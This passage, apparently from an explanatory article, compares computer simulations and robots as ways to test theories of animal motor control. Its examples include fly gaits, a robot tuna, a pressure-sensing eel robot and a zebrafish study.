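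Wang-Chen and Ramdya acknowledge that these models still represent some things poorly. Most treat the body as a set of rigid parts, and their muscles and sense organs are crude. The networks often lack realistic connections or cell properties. Fluids are still hard to simulate, so the flying model uses a simplified description of the air instead of calculating how it flows round the wings. Researchers often do not know basic quantities, such as how strongly a simulated muscle or motor should respond to a command, so they leave them free to vary.

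Adjustable settings can make a wrong model look right. If a simulated leg moves at half the speed of a real fly's, its programmer can strengthen the motors until the speeds match, but learns nothing about the fly by doing so. Wang-Chen and Ramdya say that modellers may freely tune settings that only help the program run, such as the length of its time steps, but should not tune settings that represent something in the animal, such as the stiffness of a joint, just to improve the simulation.

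They warn that a simulation can easily produce plausible results and give a "false sense of confidence". Reverse simulation, which calculates forces from filmed movement, seems especially vulnerable. If the model's leg is 20 per cent too heavy, the calculated forces needed to swing it will be 20 per cent too high, but the replayed movement will still look perfect because it was copied from the film. A robot leg that was too heavy for its motors would visibly lag behind the intended movement.

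On the other hand, the recordings partly answer Webb's objection. A fly filmed on real ground has already reacted to every bump, including bumps nobody would have thought to program. The model doesn't have to contain the bumps to reproduce the fly's movements, although it may need them to work out the forces on its feet. A forward simulation lacks this advantage, because the controller encounters only the ground that someone has programmed.

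More detail does not always help. The exact shape of a fly's legs matters when simulating grooming, because the legs touch the body, but plain cylinders may be enough for walking. Wang-Chen and Ramdya recommend a complete model, from senses to movement, with detail only where the question requires it. Webb similarly advises building a rough but complete robot first, though adding a muscle to a robot is much harder than adding one to a program.

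### When each medium is the better test

Ijspeert has spent much of his career building robots, but in *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* (2026), an article for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, he says that he always advocates trying simulation first. A simulation is generally faster, cheaper and easier to tune than a robot, and it represents some parts of the body more accurately, such as muscles and their tendons.

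Ijspeert then gives two reasons for building a robot as well as a simulation. A robot is subject to real physics, which is valuable where the contact between the body and its surroundings is hard to calculate, as in turbulent water, sand, mud or grass. It can also encounter live animals and natural sights, sounds and smells.

Ijspeert values both robots and simulations for showing that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A biologist who destroys a nerve pathway and sees the behaviour disappear has shown that the pathway is necessary. Testing whether one pathway is sufficient means switching off all the others, which is much harder in an animal but easy in a robot or a program. However, a mechanism that can produce a behaviour may not be the one the animal uses. Ijspeert writes that a simple circuit was sufficient to explain how crickets approach a song, apparently referring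 to Webb's robots. The circuit produced much of the behaviour, but it did not explain how crickets do it, because later experiments showed that their brains work differently.

A simulation is the better test when the question requires changing something that a builder can't change, or can't change on its own. *The neuromechanics of animal locomotion* (Ramdya and Ijspeert, 2023) describes a study of why insects run with three feet on the ground at a time, while large mammals at their fastest often have all their feet off the ground at some moments. Researchers simulated a fruit fly with no nervous system and searched for its fastest gaits. The three-footed gait was fastest on a vertical wall with sticky feet. On the ground without stickiness, the fastest was the bipod gait, which insects do not use in nature. This suggests that insects move as they do because they have to climb.

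The researchers also tried the bipod gait on a large six-legged robot, where it was again faster. This confirmed the ground result with real friction and impacts. The experiment did not test the more interesting part of the explanation, which concerns climbing. A robot that size would have had trouble climbing, because grip relative to weight falls as a body gets bigger.

Simulation is also the better choice when researchers need data on muscle activity or the signals of single neurons, when the animal is too small to copy, or when they need thousands of trials. In each case, they must already understand the relevant physics well enough to write it into the simulation. They probably do for the fly's gaits, because these depend on fairly simple contacts between feet and a surface.

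Swimming is hard to simulate accurately because it is hard to calculate how water flows round a bending body. Biologists had puzzled over how dolphins have enough muscle to reach their top speed, given the drag on their bodies. Engineers at MIT built a robot tuna partly to investigate this, and reported that an actively swimming body needs significantly less power than it takes to tow the same body, straight and rigid, at the same speed. The result depended on the flow of water round the robot, which nobody had to calculate because the robot swam in real water.

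Another example is an eel-like robot with sensors that measure water pressure. Thandiackal and colleagues found that the rhythm generators along its body could produce a smooth swimming wave without being connected to one another, because each could use the local pressure as its timing signal. Engineers had supposed that the connections were necessary. The water was part of the mechanism, and a simulation that modelled pressure poorly might not have shown this.

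Webb's argument applies to a controller only if the robot also responds to its surroundings. Ijspeert and colleagues' review classified 2,698 papers on robotic fish, with help from ChatGPT, and found that only 292 contributed to biology. In 224 of those, the robot repeated fixed movements without using sensors to adjust them. Such a robot can reveal a great deal about thrust and drag, but it can't test a theory of how fish steer, because it doesn't steer.

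The researchers also have to treat the robot's failures as results. If a team first trains the robot's controller to withstand unexpected conditions, as engineers do to cross the reality gap, it will see fewer failures that could show what its theory left out. ZBot's collisions were useful in this way, even though the team had to discard the trials.

The main difficulty in choosing a robot is that it should share the physics that affects the animal's behaviour, but one of the best reasons to build it is to find out which physical effects matter. The zebrafish team reduced this problem by pairing a life-sized simulation with an oversized robot and testing the robot in liquids of different viscosity. A result that holds for both bodies and in every liquid probably does not depend on the robot's size. If the result changes, as the distance travelled did, the researchers have found a physical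 effect that they need to measure in the animal.
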